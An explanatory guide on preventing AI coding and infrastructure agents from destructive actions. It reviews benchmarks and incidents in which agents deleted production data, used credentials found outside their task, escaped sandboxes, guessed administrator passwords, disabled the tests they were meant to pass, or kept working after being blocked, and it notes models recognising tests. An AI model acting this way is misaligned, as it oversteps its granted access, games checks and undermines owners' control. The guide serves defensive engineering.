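An agent can understand a request and still do something the user didn't ask for or authorise. Researchers call this an overeager action when it serves the user's task and no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for it. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but a third, `.env.old`, looks like rubbish and holds the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

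The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI with six models. The researchers kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one. On average, the real agents set off at least one trap in 10.8% of runs.

In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues prepared 76 scenarios in pairs that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had consented to. In Claude Code, removing that block raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This gives owners a good reason to write the limits down, although Qu and colleagues treat it as a flaw in benchmark design, because an agent that has read its limits no longer has to infer them.

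The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the full benchmark, which also varied the prompt style, files and other features, stating the scope made a difference of only 2.6 points with GLM-4.6. The researchers regard the larger figures as an upper bound, and those figures were unstable. Without the block, one model's rate was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

On a sample of 50 runs, the automatic judge flagged everything that a human reviewer considered overeager, but about a quarter of its positive verdicts were wrong. All the errors fell in one category, which was among the five most frequent in most of the combinations the researchers broke down. The true rates of overeager behaviour are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

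Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, looked for the same behaviour more aggressively in a follow-up, *SNARE*. They generated 1,000 scenarios and ran 500 trials on each of 20 pairings of harness and model. A sampling algorithm directed more trials towards the kinds of scenario in which that pairing had already been overeager, and the researchers added small nudges to the prompts and files. Agents were overeager in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The harness accounted for 56% of the variation between pairings, the model for 21%, and the particular combination of the two for the rest. GLM-5, for example, was overeager in only 8.0% of runs in Claude Code.

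Both studies conclude that the harness matters more than the model, but they rank the harnesses in nearly opposite order. OpenHands was the safest harness in the earlier study, with a rate of 1.1% using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the worst in the later one, with a rate of 42.8% using the same model.

Part of the reason is probably that SNARE also counted any file the agent added or deleted without a request, even if the user would have welcomed the change. A harness that leaves helper scripts in the workspace would score badly even if it endangered nothing. The nudges may also have contributed. The sampling algorithm probably explains less, because the rate did not rise as the algorithm learned. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a harness.

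### When the agent is blocked

Both the PocketOS agent and Microsoft's looked for a way round a credential problem instead of stopping. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this situation by breaking the environment of solvable programming tasks, for instance by making the source folder read-only so that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. For each kind of obstacle, they defined in advance what an agent had to observe to have enough evidence to stop. They then ran eight models on 102 tasks, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

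Where only outside help could solve the problem, the agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after about seven and a half steps on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and in 34.0% of runs they continued until they reached the limit. Some guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18.0% of its runs, while several other models made few or none.

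The researchers then added a tool called `escalate_to_human`, with instructions to use it for persistent problems the agent could not fix. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents could already end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified, so the improvement did not come simply from giving them an honest way to stop. Telling them that asking for help was acceptable seems to have mattered, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the tool from that of its instructions.

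This is among the best evidence for behavioural safeguards, because the change is easy to make and it acts on the kind of moment that preceded the deletion at PocketOS. The safeguard still depends on the model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that called for it. On a separate set of tasks, a reminder from the harness once the evidence had accumulated raised that model's use of the tool from 16.3% to 42.5%. The tool also had a small drawback. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared on a retry.

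### Why the published rates are so far apart

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate that looks low compared with these. It tested 18 combinations of harness and model, each with full administrator rights, on 12 infrastructure tasks such as recovering a database or repairing a storage cluster. A reviewing model then searched the logs for dangerous commands and flagged 27 of 16,511, or 0.16%. Of those, 22 were attempts to inspect the benchmark's grading system, 19 of them on a single task. Three were destructive, including the deletion of live data on a database node, and the other two switched off a security control across a whole cluster.

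| Study | Work given to the agents | What counted | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Operations requests, most with an ambiguous target | Wrong object changed, or more done than needed | Run in which the agent acted | 55.8–67.8% |
| Same study | Same | Same | Run | 27.0–46.3% |
| Qu and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents* | Ordinary tasks with a built-in temptation | At least one trap set off | Run | 0.2–27.7% |
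| Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* | Similar tasks, selected and adjusted to provoke overreach | A trap set off, or any unrequested file added or deleted | Run | 4.8–57.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Repairs blocked until someone helps, no escalation tool | Unsafe request after sufficient evidence | Run | 3.89% |
| Gao and colleagues | Infrastructure repairs | Command flagged in a later review | Command | 0.16% |

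A run contains many commands, most of them harmless, so the rate per command will look small even if a fair number of runs include a harmful one. The 27 flagged commands in InfraBench came from 16 of the 515 runs with logs, or about 3%.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The two overeager benchmarks contain only scenarios in which a careless agent would do something wrong, and most of the requests used by Ji and colleagues require the agent to guess. InfraBench took its tasks from real operational problems and did not select them to tempt the agent. SNARE calls its figure an elicitation rate, meaning how often the tests could bring the behaviour about, and says that it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

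The definitions differ too, and InfraBench's flags may miss serious harm. In 13 of its 18 combinations, at least one attempt used a diagnostic method that could destroy evidence. On one task, opening a damaged database could discard the log needed to recover it. Yet the review produced only three flags for destructive operations. Gao and colleagues warn that their count is not a calibrated risk rate, and that a combination without flags has not been shown to be safe. For some combinations, they had logs from only one or three of the 36 scheduled runs.

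An owner therefore cannot treat any of these percentages as the chance that an agent will damage production next month. They are more useful for comparing the same set-up with and without a named target or an escalation tool.

### What training and the choice of model can change

Better training has produced one of the largest recorded improvements. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape. The result probably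 also holds for the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with extra safeguards against misuse.

The behaviour in this test is close to what went wrong at PocketOS, where the agent used a token from an unrelated file. A model that does this a twelfth as often is a real improvement that the owner gets without writing any rules. The test is less relevant to the deletion at DataTalks.Club, where the agent already had the access it used.

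It is also unclear how far tests predict an agent's behaviour at work. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's safety report on the model. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A rise of eight percentage points seems too small to explain a twelvefold drop in sandbox violations, but the audit and the sandbox test are different exercises and cheema gives no figure for Mythos 5, so the comparison is inconclusive.

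Anthropic's research gives reasons both to trust training and to doubt it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

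The last finding matters most for an owner reading safety scores, because two models can do equally well on a published test even though only one of them will behave well in a situation the test did not cover. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training methods do carry over to new situations, but a developer can't assume that a given one will. Developers are unlikely to have trained a model for a swapped state file or a misleading Windows junction.

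General ability does not guarantee safe behaviour either. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) paired each hazardous task with a harmless version of the same work. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the harmless versions and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the hazardous ones. The hazards were deliberate attacks, so the 20.9% figure does not apply to ordinary work. But the paper also found that agents did not reliably avoid risks they had explicitly recognised, so a model that can explain why deleting a live database is dangerous may still delete one.

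Changing the model can therefore be a worthwhile safeguard, but a newer version is not better in every respect. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It also described this version as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses, so an owner should compare candidates in the harness they will use, on tasks like their own, and repeat the comparison after an update.

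### Which instructions are worth writing

The most useful thing to put in a request is the exact target. "Remove the old test database for the billing project" leaves the agent to decide which database is old, which is a test, and how much to remove with it. A safer version would be:

> In the project billing-staging, delete the database billing-old and nothing else. First list the databases in that project and show me when anything last connected to billing-old. If billing-old is not listed, if anything has connected to it in the past month, or if you need a credential I have not given you, stop and tell me.

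This instruction takes a minute longer to write, but it names one object in one environment, which addresses the largest source of error that Ji and colleagues found. It also states the limit of the user's consent and requires the agent to look for evidence that could contradict its assumption. At DataTalks.Club, the equivalent would have been to list everything in the state file before running the destroy command.

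The last sentence is the stopping condition. It should describe events that the agent can observe, such as a missing name or a refused login. "Stop if anything seems wrong" is weaker, because an agent that has misread the situation may see nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues found that agents usually had the evidence they needed but carried on, so the instructions should also say explicitly that an unfinished task is acceptable. Stopping is easier if the agent has a tool for asking the user or handing the task over, so the owner should check whether the harness has one. The owner should also ask for a report of what the agent has already changed and verified, since 35.7% of the hand-over notes in that study left this incomplete.

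Standing rules belong in the project rules file, where they have a better chance of surviving a long session than a remark in the conversation. A few are worth having in almost any project that touches live systems:

- Use only the credentials provided for this task, and do not search for others.
- Before deleting or overwriting anything you did not create in this session, name it, show how you confirmed which environment it is in, and wait for an answer.
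- If a permission or login error blocks the work, report it and do not look for another route.

Each of these describes an action the agent can recognise without correctly understanding the whole situation. But an agent that has mistaken an assumption for a fact has no reason to apply "Never guess", the rule that PocketOS's agent later quoted. General appeals to be careful have the same problem.

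Even good instructions should not be the only protection against irreversible actions, because an agent that has misidentified its target can follow them as it understands them and still delete the wrong thing. An agent that runs thousands of tasks also has thousands of chances to make a rare mistake. If nobody could restore the data, its owner needs at least one safeguard that works even when the agent is certain and wrong, starting with a credential that cannot delete the data.

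## Limiting what the agent can reach

Giving an agent a credential that cannot delete data protects that data only if the agent cannot get another credential that can. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database using a token that it had found in an unrelated file and that nobody at the company had given it.

### An inventory of the agent's authority

An agent's real authority is the combined permissions of every credential it can read or obtain, on every system it can reach over the network. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its August 2026 advice, counts API keys, SSH keys, OAuth grants and authenticated sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. An SSH key lets its holder log in to a remote machine, and an OAuth grant is a user's permission for one program to act for them in another. Sessions are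 easy to overlook because a command-line tool that somebody logged in to last month may still work without a password.

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing agents. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists where the team found tokens: code repositories, `.env` settings files, the shell's command history, `.netrc` login files and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a running program). *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds logs and markdown files.

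An owner can find most of these credentials by logging in as the user account the agent runs under and searching everything that account can read. The owner should then check with the provider what each credential permits, since a label or a memory can be wrong. Crane, for example, thought the PocketOS token was for managing web addresses. The owner should also consider what else the agent could get with each credential. Microsoft points out that a command that reads cloud settings can return a key or a connection string as ordinary output. Microsoft's own agent got a new GitHub token by asking a researcher to log in.

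Take an agent whose job is to fix failing tests on the staging site of the billing project. Nothing blocks its connections to the hosting provider or to the databases, and it can read three credentials:

- the password for the staging database, in an environment variable
- a token for pushing code to the billing repository
- an account-wide token for the hosting provider, in a script that someone wrote two years ago to set up a web address

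| Operation | With all three credentials | After the owner revokes the account-wide token |
|---|---|---|
| Read, change or drop tables in the staging database | Yes | Yes |
| Push code to the billing repository | Yes | Yes |
| Change production web addresses | Yes | No |
| Delete the production volume | Yes | No |
| Delete volumes in the company's other projects | Yes | No |
| Read the production database password from the provider's settings and log in with it | Yes | No, unless the agent has already copied the password |
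| Get code into production by pushing it | If a push triggers deployment | If a push triggers deployment |

The owner would probably have said this agent had access to staging and one repository. The agent never needed the forgotten token for its task, so removing the token would not hinder its work. Revoking the token at the provider is safer than deleting the script, because copies of the token may survive in the repository's history.

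Revoking the token does not close the route in the last row of the table. If the provider deploys whatever reaches the main branch, the agent could push a migration that drops a database table, and the deployment would run it with production credentials that the agent never saw. An inventory therefore has to include the programs that act on what the agent writes. Requiring another person's approval before code reaches the main branch would close this route.

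Even a careful inventory goes out of date when somebody saves a new token, so the owner also needs to make stray credentials harder to reach or less harmful.

### Separate accounts for production and development

When production and development are in separate accounts, the provider refuses a development credential in production, even if the agent supplies the exact identifier of a production database. This protects production when the agent mistakes its target, as happened in most of the incidents. Separate accounts would have cost DataTalks.Club only a few dollars a month. Larger companies must also maintain duplicate configuration and produce realistic test data, since many faults don't appear on a staging site with only a few invented customers.

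People often undo the separation for that reason. Someone debugging a fault that appears only with real data puts the production password in the development settings and forgets to remove it. The provider then receives a valid production credential, so the account boundary no longer helps.

The boundary can also disappear by accident. In an older Replit system, copying an app also copied its database connection details, so both apps shared one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

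On Railway, administrators can mark an environment as restricted, which hides its variables and logs from other team members. According to Abdelwahab, those members can still trigger a deployment there by pushing code, so this control does not block the route in the last row of the table either.

### What Replit's split still lets through

Replit now gives each app a development database and, once the user publishes the app, a production database. The agent can edit the development database but not the production one. For most apps, it can read production data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. A command like the one that emptied SaaStr's production database would now normally reach only development data.

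Changes to the database's structure still reach production. If the agent removes a column in development, publishing the app also removes that column and its data from production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves. Renaming a column is a less obvious danger because it can look like removing one column and adding another. Unless the user confirms the rename when asked, Replit drops the old column's data.

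The app's own code also runs in both environments. Each environment sets its own value for `DATABASE_URL`, so the same code works on test data in the editor and on live data once published. If the agent writes a clean-up routine that deletes too many rows, the routine will do no harm in development but will delete live data in production, even though the agent itself never had production access.

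Replit's restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages. In its documentation, Replit advises users to check their stored secrets for other database connections, such as `SUPABASE_DATABASE_URL`, because the app may be using one of those instead. An agent that can read such a secret could presumably change live data directly.

The split is still a large improvement. A mistaken command used to destroy live data immediately, but most mistakes now have to go through publishing first, where someone might notice them.

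### Narrower tokens

A token can be limited by the operations it permits, the resources it covers and the environment it works in. Railway's four kinds of access differ mainly in resources and environment.

| Railway access | What it covers | Could it have deleted PocketOS's production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace the user belongs to | Yes; this is the kind the agent found |
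| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Yes, if it covered production; no, if limited to staging |
| OAuth | Permissions the user grants to an outside app | Only if the user had granted that permission |

Abdelwahab admits that the easiest path through Railway's set-up led to the broadest of these tokens. A broad token is also tempting because it works the first time in every project. A token that is too narrow causes an error that someone fixes the same day, whereas excess access causes no symptoms until something uses it.

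Limits on the operation itself are more precise. In an AWS example from *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), a temporary credential permits only one action: adding an inbound rule to one named firewall group. An agent with that credential could open the wrong port but could not delete a database. AWS cannot always restrict which port the rule opens, so the port needs a separate check.

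Restricting an agent's permissions takes work, because someone has to find out which ones a task needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed", but does not offer an answer. A workable approach is to start with read access, record which requests the provider refuses, and have a person decide whether to add each permission.

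Tokens with narrow permissions tend to gain broader ones over time. After repeated refusals, someone may grant an agent administrator access to finish a job and never remove it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with this problem. Its owner grants broad access to finance, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at the initial deployment.

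### Tokens that expire with the task

If a token stops working when its task ends, nobody can find a usable copy two years later. The six agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the task is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed.

Expiry does not prevent mistakes made while a token is valid. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, while the tokens in He and Yu's system last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 900 seconds on AWS, the shortest session AWS allows. Short lifetimes therefore protect against stray credentials far better than against an agent's wrong decision during the task the credential was issued for.

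Short-lived tokens also need a service to issue and renew them, and a long job may outlast its token. When that happened to Microsoft's agent, it turned its short-lived credential into a long-lived one by obtaining and saving a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens without another login. People who tire of logging in do much the same when they save a permanent key next to the temporary one. Renewal should happen somewhere the agent cannot reach, and the agent should get an error message with instructions to stop and report.

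Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard ties a token to a secret key that the sender must prove it holds. A token copied from a log is then useless without the key, but DPoP helps little if the agent can read both.

Railway offers short-lived tokens through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and no token is saved on disk. However, an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, and an old account token on the same disk would still work. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that the server's fixed set of tools means an agent cannot "go rogue".

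### Keeping secrets out of files, variables and context

Security advice has long favoured environment variables over files for storing secrets, because the secrets need not be written to disk. NVIDIA's team considers that reasonable when only the owner's code runs in the environment. But an agent that can run commands can print every variable with `env` or `printenv`. It can also find credentials that command-line tools save in predictable places.

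In some of NVIDIA's tests, network limits stopped the team from sending secrets out directly, so the team prompted the agent to reveal them in the chat. These were deliberate attacks, and the post gives no success rates. Accidents can happen without an attacker, though, because an agent troubleshooting a failed login has an ordinary reason to look for another credential.

NVIDIA recommends a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and releases one only when a particular process needs it. The owner has to rewrite scripts that read passwords from files, and developers lose some convenience. A secrets manager also gives little protection if the agent can query it directly, or if a helper script prints the secret in an error message.

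The model's context is harder to protect. A legitimate command may return a password stored in a configuration file, and the password can then pass into summaries, saved memory and sub-agents. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model receives it. Such a filter will presumably miss passwords in unfamiliar formats, so it is safer to keep secrets that could be used to destroy production out of anything the agent might open.

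### A broker that holds the credential

A broker is a program that keeps the credential and acts on the agent's behalf. In Microsoft's version, the agent's tools receive a handle, a meaningless string that stands in for the credential. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy checks the handle and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a handle for pushing to one repository can't be used to push to another. Standard programs such as Git work unmodified because they ask for credentials in the usual way.

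This would have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a stray token, unless the old token was also inside the sandbox. It would not by itself have stopped a permitted request with the wrong target. A broker must also be able to interpret requests to every service the agent uses, and those services change. Microsoft found that an MCP server could quietly expand what it offered after the company had approved it.

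He and Yu's Sovereign Execution Broker goes further and ties each credential to one approved change:

1. The agent, which has no credential for changing production, proposes one operation on one target with exact settings.
2. A separate admission service checks the proposal against the owner's policies. If it passes, the service signs a certificate containing the proposal, an expiry time, a record of the target's current state and a number that can be used only once.
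3. To make the change, the agent's software sends its request and the certificate to the broker. The broker checks the signature and confirms that the operation, target and settings match the proposal.
4. The broker checks that the certificate is still current. It refuses if the certificate has expired, if the policies have changed, if an administrator has revoked outstanding certificates, or if the target has changed too much since approval.
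5. The broker confirms that either the platform or a proxy can enforce every limit in the proposal. It then marks the single-use number as spent, so nobody can use the certificate again.
6. The broker obtains a short-lived credential for that change, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

In He and Yu's example, an agent gets approval to open a firewall port for part of a network. Someone decommissions that part of the network before the agent acts, so the broker refuses the request.

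These safeguards only work if the agent cannot bypass them by calling the cloud provider directly. On AWS, the design therefore uses organisation-wide policies that deny high-risk changes by any identity other than the broker and the temporary sessions it creates. On Kubernetes, the agent's account can observe and propose changes but cannot create, update or delete protected resources.

He and Yu built a prototype of the broker and tested it against nine kinds of invalid request or fault, including reused certificates, mismatched requests and an unreachable revocation service. It rejected all 1,000 cases of each kind. Revocations took effect within 5.2 seconds. They also simulated 50 crashes. Nothing changed in the 25 that happened before the broker called the cloud provider. In the other 25, the broker worked out afterwards what had happened and did not repeat any change.

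The median delay was 28.2 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 136.9 on AWS, which hardly matters for an occasional infrastructure change. (The paper's conclusion gives 195 milliseconds for AWS, but its detailed measurements support the lower figure.) A larger drawback is that agents cannot change anything while the broker is down. The broker also rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload when He and Yu set it to tolerate no change in a target's state. Under that setting, an edited description was enough to cause a rejection.

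Each test violated a particular check, so the perfect rejection rate shows that the checks worked as designed. No language model attempted real operational work in these tests, so they don't measure how often the broker would block useful work or how often the admission service would approve a well-formed but mistaken proposal. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker will carry out a faulty proposal once the admission service has approved it.

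### Sandboxes for files and network traffic

A sandbox limits what the agent can find in the first place, which would have protected the live files in the Windows incident.

Microsoft chose its small virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. NVIDIA accepts either if the owner configures them properly. For accidental damage, what owners put inside the sandbox probably matters more than which type they choose. Developers often share their whole home folder with the sandbox for convenience, which gives the agent access to every token saved there.

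Write access can also undo the isolation. If the agent can edit a shell's start-up file or Git's configuration, another program may later run what the agent wrote, possibly outside the sandbox. NVIDIA advises letting the agent write only within a workspace from which nothing executes. The agent must also be unable to change the settings that define the sandbox.

For outgoing traffic, the usual advice is to block everything except the addresses the task needs. This would have stopped Microsoft's agent from sending a screenshot to a public text-recognition service. It takes extra work whenever the agent needs a new package or website. It also offers little protection when one address serves both harmless and harmful requests. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging system hosted by Railway, so a list that allowed Railway's API would not have blocked the deletion.

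According to Turner, the NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to a locally run model with no external network. Few agents that manage cloud services could work at the strictest level. The NCSC also warns that an agent might escape through a weakness in the sandbox, and it recommends several layers of isolation with regular configuration checks.

### Official guidance on agent identity

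The agencies also agree that each agent should have its own identity instead of borrowing a person's. Many agents on developers' laptops run under the developer's account. Fisher and Galluzzo object that such an agent can do everything the developer can, and that nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. An agent with its own identity can have fewer rights than its user, and the owner can revoke those rights without locking anyone out.

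The permissions of the person using an agent are a sensible maximum for the agent, but by default it should have fewer. NVIDIA advises matching the two, which prevents a junior employee from borrowing a powerful agent's access (the confused deputy problem). However, matching doesn't help when the person's own permissions are too broad. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as an engineer whose role was broader than expected. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it.

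The six agencies' May 2026 guidance is the most detailed. It recommends keeping a register of approved agents, denying access to any agent or key not on it, and banning agents from changing their own privileges. It includes scenarios but no measurements of how much damage these steps prevent.

The NCSC had already advised using temporary credentials and granting the least access for the shortest time, drawing on the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Formal guidance will replace its provisional August advice, according to the magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

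NIST is at an earlier stage and has not yet published the practical guide it plans. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST continued its series of posts in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

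Fisher and Galluzzo argue that existing standards already cover the essentials, so owners need not wait for that guide. OAuth 2.0 can issue limited, short-lived tokens, and a newer extension to it, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request a specific permission instead of a broad category. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other systems can verify.

### When the agent's job is to change production

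An owner might accept these limits for a test agent but object that an agent deployed to change production systems needs permission to do so. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would largely avoid this problem. Companies that already use agents to repair live systems need another solution.

"Production rights" cover far more than most jobs require. An agent that restarts servers, for example, does not need permission to delete databases. Microsoft's current rule for its production-repair agent lets it read freely, requires a person to approve its changes, and blocks deletions. Some destructive operations have harmless names. Overwriting a table can lose as much data as deleting it, so the owner has to sort permissions by what each one can destroy.

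Temporary elevation helps with rights that the agent needs only occasionally. The agent normally has read access and receives permission to change one resource for, say, 15 minutes. An agent working on staging would then hold no production rights. An agent with elevated access could still make the wrong change to that resource during those 15 minutes. If a script grants every request automatically, elevation does little more than delay the agent.

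A separate executor can often replace an agent's broad permissions with a few prepared operations. Suppose an agent has to clean up old preview sites, the temporary copies that developers create to show their work. Its owner could write a small service that holds the delete credential and accepts only the name of a preview site more than seven days old. The agent might still remove a preview that somebody wanted, but no request to this service could delete the production database. The owner has to write each operation in advance, so the agent cannot improvise during an unfamiliar outage, when improvising might help most.

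None of these fully answers the objection for an open-ended task such as "get our cloud bill down", where nobody can list the deletions in advance. The owner can first give the agent read access to produce a list of named resources, then issue a credential that covers only the approved ones. If nobody catches a mistake in the list, the credential will permit that mistake too. The owner can still exclude the customer database from every such credential, so that a person would have to delete it by hand.

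## Checking each action against fixed rules

When an agent's job includes deleting things, limits on its credentials cannot prevent every wrong deletion, so a gate has to check each request. The simplest gates apply fixed rules without a language model, so the same request always gets the same result, however confident the agent is.

### From a request to a recorded result

Suppose an agent wants to delete the database billing-old. A well-built gate handles the request in five steps:

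1. The agent proposes the deletion. It cannot carry it out alone, because it has no credential for the provider.
2. The gate finds the real target. It looks up which database has that name, which project and environment it belongs to, and whether anything still connects to it.
3. A policy allows the request, denies it, or escalates it to a person or a reviewing model.
4. If the policy allows the request, a separate process that does hold the credential runs exactly what the gate checked.
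5. A log outside the agent's reach records the request, the target, the rule that decided it and the outcome.

The second step does the most to prevent accidents, because most of the agents in the incidents had misidentified what they were changing. On the Windows computer, following each junction to its destination would have shown that the files were in the live folders. At PocketOS, looking up the volume's identifier would have shown that it held production data. The gate has to do this lookup itself, because if it relies on the agent's description of a volume as "staging", it will repeat any mistake the agent has made.

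The gate must also fail closed, meaning it denies requests when part of it breaks, for instance when the policy file is missing or the provider does not respond to the lookup.

### Lists, typed tools and policy languages

Denylists rarely interrupt work, but they miss any dangerous command their author did not foresee. Allowlists interrupt work more often, because any command not on the list fails until someone adds it. A careless entry can still let dangerous commands through. For example, allowing `python` or `npm run` lets the agent run any script it can write.

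Both kinds of list work badly on shell commands, because a shell command is a small program. It can refer to the same file in many ways or start another program that does the damage. A rule that blocks commands containing dangerous words would have allowed the "diff" command that wiped the Supabase website.

Narrow typed tools avoid much of this problem. Instead of a shell, the agent gets operations such as "restart this server" or "delete this preview site" that accept only certain kinds of value. The gate then checks a server's identifier or a site's name rather than interpreting code. However, a single general tool can bring the problem back. For instance, a tool that runs any database query accepts a program as its argument, which the gate would have to interpret.

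As the rules multiply, it helps to move them from individual tools into a policy engine, a program that checks requests against rules written in a dedicated language. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) notes that a verification standard from the security organisation OWASP requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to make access decisions for agents.

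Cedar, a language developed by Amazon, describes each request by who is acting, what the action is, which resource it affects and the context. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. An owner could permit agents to delete test databases and separately forbid them to delete anything that holds customer data. Open Policy Agent is more general. Its rules, written in a language called Rego, can examine any structured document, including a long list of proposed changes. Both engines only return a decision, which the software that requested it must enforce.

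### A rule for Terraform plans

Terraform suits this kind of check because it can list its changes before making them. The owner replaces the agent's direct access to Terraform with a tool that creates a plan, saves it, converts it to structured text and passes that text to Open Policy Agent. For each resource, the plan gives the proposed actions and the resource's current settings, including its tags (labels that the owner attaches). This rule refuses any plan that would delete a resource tagged as production:

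```
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    r.change.before.tags.environment == "production"
    msg := sprintf("would delete production resource %s", [r.address])
}
```

The first line inside the braces goes through the resources in the plan. The next two select those currently tagged "production" that Terraform would delete. The last line produces a message naming each one. If there are no messages, the tool applies the saved plan. It must not create a new plan, because the new one might contain different changes. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was created.

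At DataTalks.Club, the plan for `terraform destroy` would have included every part of the course platform. If Grigorev had tagged those resources as production, the rule would have blocked the plan and listed them. The agent's mistake about the state file would not have mattered, because the rule checks the resources that Terraform is about to delete.

The rule depends entirely on the tag, however. If nobody has tagged the database, the third condition fails, the rule produces no message and the deletion goes ahead. A safer version refuses every deletion unless the resource has a tag marking it as disposable:

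```
not r.change.before.tags.environment == "test"
```

Replacing the production check with this line protects untagged databases, so the owner must tag old test resources before an agent can remove them. Some resources, such as the associations between networks and routing tables, cannot carry tags and need an exception.

Even with good tags, the original rule has gaps:

| Request | What the plan contains | Result |
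|---|---|---|
| Destroy everything in the old state file | Deletions of production resources | Refused |
| Change a setting that forces Terraform to replace the database | A deletion and a creation | Refused |
| Run Terraform without its state file, as Claude first did that evening | Only creations | Allowed; duplicates appear |
| Set a database's backup retention to zero | An update | Allowed; Amazon deletes the existing automated backups |
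| Remove the production tag, then delete the database | An update, then a deletion of an untagged resource | Both allowed |
| Delete the database with Amazon's command-line tool | No plan exists | The request never reaches the rule |

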